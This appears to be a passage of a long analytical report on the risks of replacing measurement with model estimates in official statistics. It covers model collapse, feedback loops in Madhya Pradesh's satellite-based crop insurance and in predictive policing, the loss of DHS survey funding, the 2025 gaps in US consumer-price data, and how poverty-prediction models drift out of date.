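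These results are the main reason many researchers think the alarm about collapse is exaggerated. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, some of which conflict. In one experiment with images, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called that collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took it as evidence that collapse had been avoided. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most frightening predictions assume developers delete all their real data, which nobody does, but they still take the loss of rare cases seriously.

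*Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1 percent of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is compatible with the finding that error stays limited. An error that stays at 1.6 times its starting value hasn't grown out of control, but it isn't falling either, and developers collect more data because they expect it to fall.

The error keeps falling only if new real data keeps arriving. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) give an exact condition for the Gaussian case with accumulation. It depends on the share of the whole dataset that newly added real values make up in each round. The estimates converge on the truth if and only if the sum of these shares over all rounds grows without limit.

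Any constant share of real data in each new batch, even 1 percent, is enough to keep reducing the error of the average, but this can be very slow. If every batch is entirely real, halving the squared error takes twice as many rounds. If 90 percent of each batch is synthetic, it takes about 32 times as many.

The source of the synthetic data also matters. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another. A model in such a network can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if the model producing the data relies only on stable sources. By this reasoning, a crop map trained on the Cropland Data Layer is fairly safe from collapse as long as the layer continues to be trained on new reports from farmers.

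### Filtering by an outside verifier

Instead of adding new real data, a model's developers can use a verifier, which is a person or another model that rejects bad synthetic examples before the next round of training. AI developers often filter AI-generated labels this way. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) used 500 real images to train a model to draw handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own drawings. The digits degenerated without a filter, but with one they became about as clear as those of a model trained on all 60,000 images in the collection.

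The improvement came from the verifier, which added information that the 500 images didn't contain. Yi and colleagues proved for linear regression that the verifier also limits how far the model can improve. Their verifier has its own estimate of the correct weights and accepts any example that is close enough to it. Over many rounds the model converges on that estimate, which they call the verifier's "knowledge center". If the estimate differs from the truth, the early gains level off and may reverse. A stricter or looser filter changes how fast the model converges but not what it converges to.

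Suppose a district officer reviews a population model's village estimates each year and removes those that look implausible, and the office retrains the model on the rest. If the officer believes households average 4.5 people when they really average 5.2, the model will drift towards 4.5. The officer will reject fewer estimates each year, so the filtered estimates will look more and more consistent.

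Even a verifier with access to the truth can filter too strictly. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) found that when retraining updates only some of a model's weights, tightening the filter lowers the error at first but then raises it because too few examples pass. A strict filter can also select mostly examples that the model already gets right, and training on them improves it little.

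### How far the analogy holds for official statistics

Official data can inherit errors just as generative models do, because reusing a model's estimates once is enough to pass them on. Mali's statistical office plans to draw later survey samples from a partly modelled census, so a village the model missed may also be missing from the surveys that could have revealed the mistake. Rare cases are also at risk in official data, though mostly for a different reason. Generative models lose them when a random sample misses them, whereas fitting a poverty map even once pulls them towards the average.

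A runaway decline over 100 generations is much less plausible. A model refitted after each ten-yearly census would take a thousand years to go through that many, and none of these studies documents an official figure degrading this way. Statistical offices also have an advantage over developers who collect text from the web, because they can know which of their records are measurements. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) analyses how to weight new real data against synthetic data at each step, which requires being able to tell them apart. An office that publishes counted and estimated people as one total, as Burkina Faso's did in its regional tables, makes it much harder for everyone who uses its figures to separate the two.

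The reassuring results about accumulation apply least well to population estimates. They assume the true values don't change, so a real value from the first generation is as good as a new one. Populations move and grow, so keeping an old count, such as Congo's from 1984, does not limit the error in a current estimate.

Weather forecasting shows that training one model on another's estimates can work well, even when the conditions being estimated change by the hour. The reanalyses that Parker examined blend observations with a model's forecasts, so any forecasting model trained on them learns partly from another model's output. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind trained on a European reanalysis called ERA5, outperformed Europe's leading conventional forecasting model on most of the measures DeepMind tested in 2023.

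A simplified example shows why the errors don't keep growing. Suppose a weather model makes the air 0.1 °C too warm in every cycle, and each new starting point is a weighted average of 80 percent forecast and 20 percent accurate observation. The error grows until it settles at 0.4 °C, where each cycle's observations remove as much warmth as the model adds. Without observations, it would reach 1 °C after ten cycles and keep growing. A crop-insurance model retrained on its own yield estimates would likewise have no observations to limit its error.

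Weather stations, balloons and satellites supply reanalysis with new observations within hours, while some countries have gone decades without a census. Reanalysis is therefore a much better precedent for Canada's crop estimates, which are checked against a survey of farmers every November, than for population figures in places that census takers can't reach.

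## Can acting on an estimate change the data used to check it?

India's national crop insurance scheme, the Pradhan Mantri Fasal Bima Yojana (PMFBY), pays farmers when the harvest in their area is poor. Most states measure the harvest at least partly by cutting and weighing crops. In Madhya Pradesh, a large farming state in central India, a model's estimate alone determines the harvest figure for the main crops. The scheme compares each harvest with those of past years, so today's estimates can affect later payouts, and officials expect to train later models on them. This would be a feedback loop, in which a model's output alters the data used to train or check that model or a later one.

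### From cut plots to satellite estimates

The scheme mostly insures crops by area, usually a village or a few villages under one council. For each crop, officials choose fields at random, mark out a small plot in each, harvest it and weigh the result. An area generally needs 8 to 24 of these crop-cutting experiments per crop, and India carries out more than a million a year. If the average yield is too low, every insured farmer who grows the crop there gets a payout at the same rate.

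A crop cut is a measurement, but it is laborious and people can tamper with it. *Implementation of Yield Estimation System based on Technology (YES-TECH) in Madhya Pradesh* (Mahaur and Khurana, 2026), a study for the Centre for Science and Environment in New Delhi, describes disputes over which plots officials chose, how large the plots were and how much farmers had lost. Payouts sometimes arrived years late.

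In 2023 the national government introduced YES-TECH, which combines crop cuts with model estimates and gives the model at least 30 percent of the weight. It was meant to gradually reduce dependence on the manual system, according to the Mahalanobis National Crop Forecast Centre's *Invitation for Expression of Interest (EoI) for Empanelment of agencies* (2023). Mahaur and Khurana list five states that gave the model 30 percent of the weight and three that gave it 40 percent. By August 2026 the model's weight had reached 50 percent in some states, according to the government briefing *Pradhan Mantri Fasal Bima Yojana* (PIB, 2026).

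Madhya Pradesh went straight to 100 percent in 2023 for soybean, rice and wheat. It had already used estimates from a pilot to pay claims for 2022.

*YES-TECH for crop loss estimation*, a slide presentation on the state's system, describes a soybean model that takes five years of satellite and weather data as inputs and learns from yields measured in crop cuts. Clouds hide the fields during the monsoon, so the state relies on radar, which passes through them. Staff also visit about 131,000 points across the state to record which crop is growing and how healthy it looks. Officials call this "ground truthing", but staff record things such as plant height, foliage and soil moisture and don't weigh a harvest. Their visits can therefore confirm that a field contains soybean, but not how much it yields.

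The state still carried out crop cuts in the 2024 monsoon season. For soybean, they no longer affected the payout.

### A payout worked through

The scheme's rulebook, PMFBY (2023), sets the claim by a formula:

claim = (threshold yield − this season's yield) / threshold yield × sum insured

The insurer calculates the threshold by averaging the best five of the past seven years' yields and multiplying the result by a percentage the state chooses. If the season's yield is above the threshold, nobody receives a payout.

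Mahaur and Khurana work through two soybean examples, both with a percentage of 90, a sum insured of Rs 42,000 per hectare and a yield this season of 750 kg per hectare. The last column below adds an invented case of shrinkage.

| | Accurate history | Understated history | Accurate history, shrunken estimate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average of best five years (kg/ha) | 1,110 | 847 | 1,110 |
| Threshold yield (kg/ha) | 999 | 762 | 999 |
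| Yield used for this season (kg/ha) | 750 | 750 | 894 |
| Claim per hectare | Rs 10,468 | Rs 677 | about Rs 4,400 |

If the yield history is accurate, a farmer who harvests about a third less than usual gets Rs 10,468 per hectare. If the history understates past yields, the same harvest is only just below the threshold for a payout, and the farmer gets almost nothing.

The shrinkage example assumes that the model captures only 60 percent of the shortfall from 1,110 to 750 kg, so it estimates the season's yield at 894 kg. The model misses 40 percent of the loss, but the claim falls by 58 percent because the first 111 kg of any shortfall is uninsured. A farmer would get nothing until the true yield fell below 925 kg, instead of 999 kg. The 60 percent figure is not an estimate of how much the state's models shrink shortfalls.

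### Why did soybean payouts fall?

The magazine Down To Earth (2026) reported in August that payouts for monsoon crops in three districts of Madhya Pradesh (Bhopal, Sehore and Vidisha) fell from Rs 2.18 billion in 2018 to Rs 552 million in 2024. Many large soybean growers there blame the satellites and want crop cuts back. Mahaur and Khurana interviewed about 50 farmers in the districts, as well as officials and insurers, to find out why.

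The farmers' best argument concerns empty pods. Several described soybean that looked lush and ready for harvest but had no beans inside, and an agricultural officer in Bhopal confirmed multiple cases. State officials blamed farming practices and seed varieties, not the technology. They may be right about the cause, but a field of empty pods still has a low yield. A model that judges plants from above could easily miss that, while a crop cut would catch it because the beans are weighed.

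Other complaints also apply to crop cuts. One farmer asked what a satellite would do about a herd of deer that had ruined his crop. Randomly placed crop cuts would probably have missed his field too, and the scheme's main cover pays for losses across an area.

There is also considerable evidence that people manipulated the old measurements. Small farmers said that big landowners used their ties to village officials and politicians to get large payouts. District officials said that local staff had often under-reported yields, and sometimes arranged payouts where no crop had failed. Insurers agreed. At a public discussion in May 2026, which Down To Earth (2026) also reported, an insurance executive pointed out that high claims had coincided with high production. All this is testimony, and nobody audited the old crop cuts, but it comes from people with different interests, including small farmers,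 who don't benefit from lower payouts as insurers do.

If Mahaur and Khurana are right, paying farmers on the basis of crop cuts had corrupted the crop cuts before anyone used a satellite. Each understated yield raised that year's payout, then stayed in the yield history and lowered the thresholds for later years. They conclude that this is the main reason claims are smaller today, and that YES-TECH has not failed.

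This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. The threshold leaves out the two worst of the seven years, so one or two years of faked losses would hardly change it, and understatement would have to continue for longer to do much harm.

Most of the fall in payouts also came too early for the satellites to have caused it. According to *YES-TECH for crop loss estimation*, soybean payouts per insured hectare across the state fell by 78 percent between 2020 and 2021, a year before the pilot began. They roughly halved again by 2023 and returned to about the 2021 level in 2024. State officials say crops have also done better since 2022, which would reduce payouts under any method, though the farmers dispute this.

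The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the officials' statement that the models have inherited the errors of the old crop cuts. Suppose local staff understated every past yield by a quarter, and a model trained on those yields understates this season's by a quarter too. The claim is still Rs 10,468, because the formula depends only on the ratio between the season's yield and the threshold. The Rs 677 example works because the past yields are wrong while this season's 750 kg is right. A similar mismatch could occur if manipulation varied between villages, since a model trained on many villages would give those with the most manipulation higher yields than their own records do.

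### Do the model and the crop cuts agree?

The state's slides compare the model's estimates with harvests, which Mahaur and Khurana did not do. The agreement is worst for soybean, the crop in dispute. The estimates were within 20 percent of the crop cuts in 67 percent of areas for irrigated wheat and 47 percent for irrigated rice, but in only 30 percent of 5,266 areas for soybean. In the group of districts that contains Bhopal and Vidisha, they were that close in 28 of 391 areas.

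A disagreement between the crop cuts and the model doesn't show which is wrong. People who want bigger payouts would report yields that are too low, so manipulation should push the crop cuts below the model's estimates. The two figures differed by more than 40 percent in one direction in 239 areas of the Bhopal and Vidisha group, and by more than 40 percent in the opposite direction in 679 of the 1,398 areas in the neighbouring group that contains Sehore. Manipulation for payouts can explain only one of these patterns. The soybean comparison also dates from 2024, when crop cuts no longer determined payouts and farmers had less reason to influence them. Errors in the model, honest mistakes in crop cutting, or both must account for much of the remaining disagreement.

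Maharashtra has large gaps too, like Madhya Pradesh. At the May discussion, its director of agricultural planning said that the two methods gave very different yields in some districts, and he called for independent analysis.

Farmers mentioned faster payment more often than any other advantage. Wheat and rice growers told Mahaur and Khurana that their money now arrived on time, and some rice growers in Jabalpur district got payouts after years without any. The model may not be the only reason. A separate reform imposes a 12 percent penalty on late payments, according to Outlook Business' *Centre Releases ₹3,200 Crore Crop Insurance for Farmers Hit by Natural Disasters*. Some farmers still face delays. Makhan Singh Mewada, a farmer in Sehore who lost more than a third of his soybean in 2025, told Down To Earth that he had heard nothing a year after filing his claim.

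The national Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers Welfare told parliament in 2025 that nobody had disputed the claims for the 2023 monsoon season (*Assessment of Crop Losses Through Satellite*, 2025). But in September 2026 farmers held tractor rallies across Madhya Pradesh to protest against satellite surveys and unpaid claims from 2024–25. More than 200 tractors took part in Bhopal district alone, according to the Free Press Journal's *Over 200 Tractors Hit Roads As Farmers Rally Against Satellite-Based Crop Surveys* (2026).

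The state shows no sign of abandoning the new system. In May its cabinet extended the insurance scheme for five years, and *MP Cabinet Approves Rs 11,608 Crore Crop Insurance Scheme for 5 Years* (2026) reports that the scheme still uses satellites and weather data. In July the state paid Rs 14.6 billion to about 1.05 million farmers for the 2025 monsoon season, according to the news agency IANS's *MP CM transfers Rs 1,460 crore crop insurance to farmers* (2026). Payments for all of 2023–24 came to Rs 9.6 billion. Large payouts are therefore still possible under the new system, though the July total includes crops that the state assesses by crop cuts and doesn't show whether soybean growers got enough.

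Mahaur and Khurana recommend that other states move gradually towards giving the model 100 percent of the weight. Their interviews provide good reasons not to return to the old crop cuts unchanged, but they don't justify relying entirely on the model for soybean, when its estimates disagree so often with the only measurements available.

### Will the system correct itself?

Officials and insurers expect the problem to shrink as the model's yields gradually replace the old crop cuts in the threshold, which they believe will make the threshold more accurate. Officials also expect the models to improve as they train on "technology-based yield values".

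The threshold could recover if the old history is too low and the new estimates are accurate. Five ordinary seasons would then be enough to fill the best five years and raise the threshold in the example from 762 to 999 kg. By that reasoning, payouts for a given loss should return to normal by about 2028. Mahaur and Khurana suggest using an "ideal yield" as the benchmark until then.

A constant percentage bias in the model would also cancel out eventually. Suppose the model overestimates every yield by 10 percent. While the threshold still comes from accurate crop cuts, the model estimates a true yield of 750 kg as 825 kg, and the claim falls from Rs 10,468 to about Rs 7,300. Once the same model has supplied all seven past yields, the threshold is also 10 percent too high, and the claim returns to Rs 10,468.

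Shrinkage doesn't cancel in this way. If the model's estimates also show only 60 percent of the gap between each past yield and 1,110 kg, the best five years in the example still average 1,110 kg, so the threshold stays at 999 kg and the claim at about Rs 4,400, however long the state waits.

There is much less reason to expect estimated yields to help train a new model. An estimated yield contains no information about the harvest beyond what was already in the model and its inputs. If the model can't detect empty pods, its estimates for fields with empty pods will be too high, and a new model trained on those estimates will also predict high yields for such fields.

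At best, a successor trained this way would still detect 60 percent of a shortfall. If each retraining instead lost a tenth of what the previous model detected, the model would detect 44 percent of the shortfall after three retrainings, and the claim would be about Rs 1,950. After seven, the claim would be zero. Model collapse usually takes many generations to do serious damage, but an insurance threshold can turn a modest loss of signal into no payout much sooner. Each model could still score well against the estimates used to train it.

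Training on earlier estimates can average out random errors in the original crop cuts, but not errors that recur on the same kind of field. More detailed satellite images or better weather data could also improve the model, but the improvement would come from the new inputs, and someone would still have to weigh crops to confirm it.

The state has other checks, but they are less independent than they appear. Insurers run their own yield models and discuss discrepancies with the state, but models with similar inputs can easily make the same errors. The insurers think an error of 20 to 30 percent is possible. District officials said that staff sometimes visit the ground-truthing points mainly to meet targets.

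The state's slides describe the riskiest practice under the heading "Data correction", where officials use the model's estimates to correct crop cuts they consider biased. If they test the model against the corrected figures, it will seem more accurate because they have moved the measurements towards its estimates. If they train the next model on those figures, the correction will affect its estimates too. The slides also mention 300 to 400 special crop cuts in the major growing districts, which could reveal errors in the model if the state keeps the original weights.

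### When patrols follow the forecast

Predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will occur and police patrol those places, has a more direct feedback loop. Officers find crimes where they patrol, and those crimes enter the records that produce the next forecast. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled this with an urn of coloured balls, one colour for each of two districts:

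1. The police draw a ball and patrol the district of that colour.
2. They put the ball back.
3. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

Suppose two districts have the same crime rate, but past records show three times as much crime in one of them. If police patrol in proportion to recorded crime, they will spend three days in four in that district, and about three-quarters of the new crimes they find will be there. On average the records stay at three to one forever, so the forecast seems correct. If one district has even a slightly higher crime rate, nearly all patrols eventually go there.

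Crimes that residents report don't depend on where the police are. In the model, adding them to the records weakened the feedback loop but did not eliminate it. Ensign and colleagues also gave less weight to crimes found in a district that the police were already likely to visit. With that correction, the software could learn the true crime rates.

Officials in Madhya Pradesh can cut crops in any village, whatever the model predicts, and the prediction doesn't change what the beans weigh. The feedback loop comes from the state's choices about records, such as which yields it uses to set the threshold and which it uses to train the next model. The state can therefore break the loop far more easily than a police force can, as long as it keeps carrying out honest crop cuts and uses the results.

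Both cases are related to performative prediction, a term that Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative when acting on it changes the outcome it was meant to predict. A forecast of heavy traffic, for example, may persuade enough drivers to take another road that the traffic never appears. In the mathematical version, the data depend on the model in use, so each retraining works like this:

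next model = best fit to the data that the current model's use produces

Perdomo and colleagues showed that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if changes in the model affect the data only weakly and the measure of error meets certain technical conditions. A stable model is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, but a different model might have led to better results.

In the urn, patrols change which crimes enter the records but not how many occur, so it is not performative in this strict sense. Real patrols may also deter crime, which would make the forecast performative. Crop insurance could become performative if payouts influenced what farmers planted. Many growers in the three districts are already switching from soybean to wheat and rice, but they told Mahaur and Khurana they were doing so because their soybean varieties had become less productive. If low payouts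 led the growers with the worst harvests to stop planting soybean, the average soybean yield would rise, and a model that had overestimated it would begin to look accurate.

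## Why does measurement stop, and what can no longer be checked?

Madhya Pradesh was still cutting and weighing soybean in 2024, a year after the results stopped affecting payouts. Many other places have reduced or ended measurement.

Measurement most often stops because it is expensive. In the median country with data, a survey of household consumption costs about $1.3 million, and revisiting the households on a social aid register costs about $31 million. These figures come from a preliminary draft of *Moving targets* by Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock (2023). A model trained on the last survey can produce next year's figure for almost nothing.

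Armed conflict, as in Burkina Faso and Mali, often keeps enumerators out of the places where aid agencies most need figures. *We Don't Know the Impact of Humanitarian Aid Cuts*, from the Center for Global development, a research institute, calls for representative data from such places so that donors can judge whether their aid works.

Falling response rates damage a survey without ending it. The error they cause in an average is:

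bias = share who don't answer × (average of those who answer − average of those who don't)

Suppose 30 percent of the households that answer a survey are poor, compared with 50 percent of those that don't. The survey understates poverty by 2 percentage points if 10 percent of households don't answer, and by 8 points if 40 percent don't. The survey team can't calculate this error from its own data, because it has no answers from the households that didn't respond. Statisticians disagree about how much a model can help. In a debate in the International Association of Survey Statisticians' *The Survey Statistician* (2026), David Haziza argued that machine learning can effectively reduce this kind of bias, and Roderick Little argued that it can't.

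A statistical office can also stop a survey because a model seems good enough to replace it, as happened with Canada's September farm survey. The saving appears in the next budget, but a later loss of accuracy is much harder to notice if the office has also dropped the survey that would have revealed it. Canada avoided this problem by keeping its November survey.

Politicians can also stop measurements that users still want. The United States did this twice in 2025, once by cancelling a contract and once by failing to pass a budget.

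### The surveys behind the maps

The Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) began in 1984. Interviewers have since visited homes in more than 90 low- and middle-income countries to ask about births, deaths, health and living conditions. Our World in Data's *The Demographic and Health Surveys brought crucial data* reports that a typical survey covers 5,000 to 30,000 households and that each country is surveyed roughly every five years. The data include locations, so researchers can match answers to satellite images. Many wealth and health maps use these surveys as their ground truth.

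The US Agency for International Development (USAID) was the main funder of the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) Program, and an American company, ICF, ran it. The latest contract, worth about $237 million, was due to run from 2024 to 2029. The Trump administration cancelled it as part of much wider aid cuts, and US support ended in February 2025, according to The DHS Program. Our World in Data counted 23 countries with surveys in preparation or under way. In ten of them, interviewers had already collected the data, but the analysis was unfinished.

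UN estimates also depend on these surveys. John Wilmoth, director of the UN Population Division, told a conference in May 2026 that they supplied 16 percent of the data on deaths of children under five, 9 percent of the data on adult deaths and 10 percent of the data on fertility used in the UN's 2024 population estimates. For the least developed countries, the shares were 57, 48 and 24 percent, as the research organisation PRB reported in *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026). For 24 countries, the DHS was the only source of data in the UN's maternal mortality estimates. Without new surveys, those estimates will rely more heavily on predictors such as national income.

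In July 2025 the Gates Foundation provided $39 million to last until June 2028, and Bloomberg Philanthropies added $4 million. The money paid to reopen the data archive to new users and to finish some of the interrupted surveys. By May 2026, the programme had released six new datasets in six months and had 15 surveys under way.

The programme is still much smaller than before. In August 2026 the demographer Jasmin Abdel Ghany told a committee of the British parliament that the emergency money covers surveys in fewer than 15 priority countries (*Written evidence*, 2026). She also said the programme has stopped training national statisticians and researching survey methods, and has no clear governance structure. A UN task force plans to report on long-term solutions in March 2027. "I don't really know what the result will be," Jacob Adetunji of the Gates Foundation said at the May conference.

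Researchers can still download the old surveys and train new mapping models on them. A map published in 2028 could therefore combine that year's satellite images with household data from 2018 and still score well in testing, because the test data would also be from 2018.

### Many users, one payer

The DHS cost the United States about $47 million a year, less than 0.1 percent of its aid budget. Its users included UN agencies, the World Bank, health charities, other donor governments and the researchers behind more than 9,000 publications. Because the data were free, an organisation gained just as much from a new survey whether or not it had helped pay for it.

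Suppose twelve organisations each gain $10 million a year from surveys that cost $47 million. Together they gain $120 million, so the surveys are well worth the money, but none of the twelve would pay for them alone, and each is better off if another pays. If the one organisation that has been paying stops, the surveys can end even though their value hasn't changed.

Events after February 2025 fit this account fairly well. The Gates grant comes to about $13 million a year, less than a third of what the United States had spent, and Adetunji reported limited success in attracting other donors. Abdel Ghany pointed out that Britain judges the results of its health aid with population data it does not fund.

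The United States never funded the surveys alone. For every dollar that USAID put into a survey between 2018 and 2024, other donors and the countries themselves added $1.46, according to Abdel Ghany, Nur and colleagues (2026), in *In the wake of USAID cuts*. Countries that had never relied on USAID money carried on without interruption. The incentive problem is worst for what all the surveys share, such as common questions, quality checks and the archive. A government has a reason to pay for a survey of its own people, but much less reason to make the results comparable with those of 90 other countries.

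Some governments may also prefer not to know what a survey would find. Abdel Ghany and colleagues mention countries where access to DHS data or findings has been blocked, sometimes because of the political implications. They argue that the old programme was too expensive and gave an American company too much control, and they want the surveyed countries to lead its replacement.

### Cuts in 45 statistical offices

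The DHS cancellation prompted a UN group, the Task Force on Sustainable Demographic and Health Statistics through Surveys, to send questions to the national statistical offices of 130 low- and middle-income countries between May and September 2025. The group published the answers that December in *A Rapid Assessment of Impact and Resilience on National Statistical Systems*.

Of the 65 offices that gave usable answers, 45 had lost funding since January 2025. They included all 11 offices in low-income countries and 19 of the 22 in sub-Saharan Africa. Of the affected offices, 71 percent reported cuts by their own governments, so foreign donors were not the only cause.

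The cuts affected 181 surveys, about four per office. Offices cancelled about one in six of them and delayed about three in ten. More than three-quarters of the affected surveys in upper-middle-income countries were still going ahead, compared with about a third in poorer countries.

When asked about the next five to ten years, 53 percent of the affected offices said they had begun or planned to use more administrative, citizen or other "non-traditional" data. That category includes tax files and reports from the public as well as satellite images, so these offices don't necessarily intend to replace surveys with models. Slightly more, 56 percent, were working to get surveys into the national budget. The cuts also made it harder to develop new methods. A third of the affected offices reported severe damage to their work on innovation and modernisation, more than for any other part of their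 operations.

The task force warns that its results are not representative. Only 68 of the 130 offices replied, and three of those said the questions did not apply. The share of all 130 offices with cuts could be anywhere from 35 percent, if none of the 62 that didn't reply had lost funding, to 82 percent, if all of them had. The replies also arrived over four months in which budgets were changing, and a single official often had to answer for an entire statistical system. The assessment is good evidence that the cuts were widespread, but it can't establish what share of offices had them.

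### The month without prices

Rich countries have had similar problems. The US consumer price index measures how fast prices and rents are rising. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) compiles it from prices its staff collect. CNN reported in 2025 that American statistics already suffered from low funding, low response rates and low public trust.

In 2025, BLS reduced its price collection to match its resources. It stopped collecting prices in Lincoln, Provo and Buffalo, and suspended an average of about 15 percent of the sample in the other 72 areas. To estimate the effect, BLS recalculated past inflation without the three cities. The 12-month rate was the same in 52 of 77 months and differed by 0.1 percentage points in the other 25, according to *More information on CPI collection reductions* (2025). This is reassuring about the three cities, but the simulation did not include the much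 larger cut elsewhere, and BLS did not measure the effect on local figures or individual items.

When a price is missing, BLS usually assumes that it changed by as much as the prices of similar items in the same area. If there are too few of those, it uses a less closely matched group of items, a method called different-cell imputation. In February 2025 this method supplied 9 percent of the imputed prices. By August it supplied 36 percent, the highest share in records going back to 2019, as Bloomberg Law's *BLS Leans More on Second-Best Option for Filling in CPI Blanks* (2025) reported. BLS had described the collection cuts as temporary, but the share was 38 percent in October 2026, according to its table *Imputation source for the commodities and services price survey, percent* (2026). These are shares of imputed prices, so they don't show what share of all prices BLS had to impute.

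Both methods need at least some prices from the current month. Much of the government shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025 because Congress had not approved a budget, so BLS collected no survey prices for October. Under its rules, the only option left was to repeat the last known price. BLS copied September's prices for goods and services into October and used rents from April. It explains in *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index* that this method tends to understate inflation when prices are rising. BLS kept the method partly because an untested last-minute change might have looked like manipulation.

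The gap closed for most goods when collectors returned in November, but it lasted six months for rents. BLS divides its sample of rented homes into six panels and visits each panel twice a year. If rents in one panel rise by 1.5 percent in six months, BLS takes the sixth root of 1.015 and records a rise of about 0.25 percent for the month. The October panel was not due for another visit until April 2026. Until then, the rent index was too low because it included no increase for October.

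Mark Bowman and Craig Brown of BLS (2026) later recalculated the index using other methods of filling the gap. The table shows the results for rent. The last column, calculated from their index values, shows the rise that each method implies for April, when staff visited the panel again.

| How October's rents were filled in | Rise in October 2025 | 12-month rise to March 2026 | 12-month rise to April 2026 | Implied rise in April 2026 |
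|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Repeat April's rents (published) | 0.00% | 2.56% | 2.79% | 0.49% |
| Copy November's rise | 0.24% | 2.81% | 2.81% | 0.26% |
| Average September's and November's rises | 0.26% | 2.83% | 2.80% | 0.23% |
| Use the panel's average rise since 2021 | 0.44% | 3.01% | 2.79% | 0.05% |
| Draw each home's change from past patterns | 0.49% | 3.06% | 2.79% | 0.00% |
| The same, adjusted for ageing buildings | 0.53% | 3.11% | 2.79% | −0.04% |

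Until March, the published rate was between 0.25 and 0.55 percentage points below the alternatives, which also differed from one another. In April, the new rents made all six versions almost identical.

The new rents also give some evidence about which method was best. Rents rose by 0.10 to 0.32 percent a month between November and March. The three methods that relied on older history imply that rents then barely moved in April, or even fell, which suggests that these methods assigned too much of the increase to October. This can't be confirmed, because the April visit measured the change over a whole year, not how much of it came before October.

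Some of the damage is permanent. *Why October Has No 12-Month Inflation Rate This Year* (The Rational Moderate, 2026) explains that BLS could not publish a 12-month inflation rate for October 2026 either, because it had no October 2025 index for comparison. This was still a mild case because the rent error lasted only six months and BLS knew exactly which data were missing. By contrast, a country that misses one DHS survey may wait another five years for the next.

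### Why bias can't be calculated without new measurements

Before April 2026, BLS could compare its methods with each other, but it couldn't determine how wrong any of them was. This follows from the definition of bias:

bias = average of (estimate − true value) = average estimate − average true value

An office with a model can always calculate the average of the model's estimates, but it needs measurements to find the average true value, or something close to it.

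Suppose an office trained a poverty model on a 2020 survey, using roofs, schooling and family size as covariates. In 2026 it collects new covariates but does not ask about consumption, and the model estimates poverty at 30 percent. That estimate could be right. It is also possible that food prices have doubled and 45 percent of people are poor, with the same roofs, schooling and family sizes as in the first case. In both cases the office has the same 2020 survey, model and new covariates. Any calculation from them, however sophisticated, will give the same result in both cases, so it cannot show which one is real.

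Offices nevertheless often rely on three kinds of evidence that seem to show whether a model is still accurate. One is its old test score, which compares predictions with true values from 2020 and so would be the same whether poverty in 2026 was 30 percent or 45. The World Bank built this difficulty into a prediction contest. Entrants trained models on three surveys, predicted poverty in three newer ones, and had to choose their final model before seeing how it scored on the hidden test data.

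The model's error range has a similar weakness, because the usual calculation assumes that new errors will follow the same pattern as past ones. In a simulation for the World Bank's *Poverty monitoring in crisis*, a model put poverty at 46 percent after a shock when the true rate was 84 percent. If that estimate had come from 10,000 randomly chosen households, the standard formula for sampling error would give a range of about ±1 point.

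Agreement between models is the most persuasive substitute for checking them against new measurements, because independent methods rarely make the same mistake by chance. But models that share covariates and training data are not independent, so they can agree and still be wrong. A World Bank team tested four kinds of model, from linear regression to deep learning, on pairs of surveys from the same country. In Afghanistan, poverty rose from 38.3 percent in 2011–12 to 54.5 percent in 2016–17, but the models trained on the earlier survey predicted between 34 and 43 percent for the later one. In Uganda, poverty rose from 18.5 to 21.9 percent after the Covid-19 lockdowns, while the models predicted a fall. The models used covariates that change slowly, such as housing, schooling and possessions.

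All four models did well in Rwanda, where poverty fell during a period of growth and the covariates improved along with incomes. An analyst with only the predictions could not have known whether a country was like Rwanda or Afghanistan.

Disagreement between two models is more useful than agreement, because it shows that at least one of them is wrong. A large change in the covariates is also a useful warning. But the imaginary office might not have seen either sign in its data, because poverty rose while the covariates stayed the same.

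The World Bank team proposes asking a few questions whose answers change quickly, such as whether the household ate meat or sugar in the past week. With such questions, the linear model predicted poverty rates of 53.3 percent for Afghanistan and 21.2 percent for Uganda, both close to the truth. This is much cheaper than a full consumption survey, but somebody still has to visit or call the households. It also works only if the link between the answers and poverty holds steady. If meat became scarce for everyone, for example, families might stop eating it without becoming poor. Yoshida, Kawashima and Takamatsu (2026), the paper behind these results, shows that estimating a poverty rate requires a stronger kind of stability than estimating average welfare does. The researchers could tell that their method had worked in Afghanistan only because a later survey measured consumption there.

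### How fast poverty models age

Even without a shock, a model gradually goes out of date, as the British population model did between censuses. The best evidence on how fast this happens comes from proxy means tests, which more than 50 low- and middle-income countries use to decide who gets aid. These tests predict consumption from simpler facts, as the World Bank did for India, but they do so for every household on a register, and those with the lowest predicted consumption qualify.

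In *Moving targets*, Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock (2023) used surveys from four African countries over ten years to test how quickly the predictions deteriorate. Even with fresh data, an average of 42.4 percent of the places in a programme went to households that were not among the poorest. This error rate rose by about 1.7 percentage points for every year without an update. Governments typically update their registers every five to eight years. If the rise were steady, the error rate would reach about 51 percent after five years and 56 percent after eight.

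Old household records caused about three times as much of this damage as the old model did. Families have children, lose a parent or sell a motorbike, but the register still contains their old details. A wealth map that uses new satellite images every year avoids some of that problem, so it might become outdated more slowly than a proxy means test. But it can still become less accurate if the relationship between the images and wealth changes.

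The speed at which models lose accuracy also varies widely. The longer draft of *Moving targets*, which covers six countries, found that errors rose by 0.8 points a year in Tanzania and 3.9 in Uganda. Simple and complex models lost accuracy at similar rates. The draft also cites earlier studies of Bolivia and Sri Lanka that found little deterioration, though these covered only one to three years.

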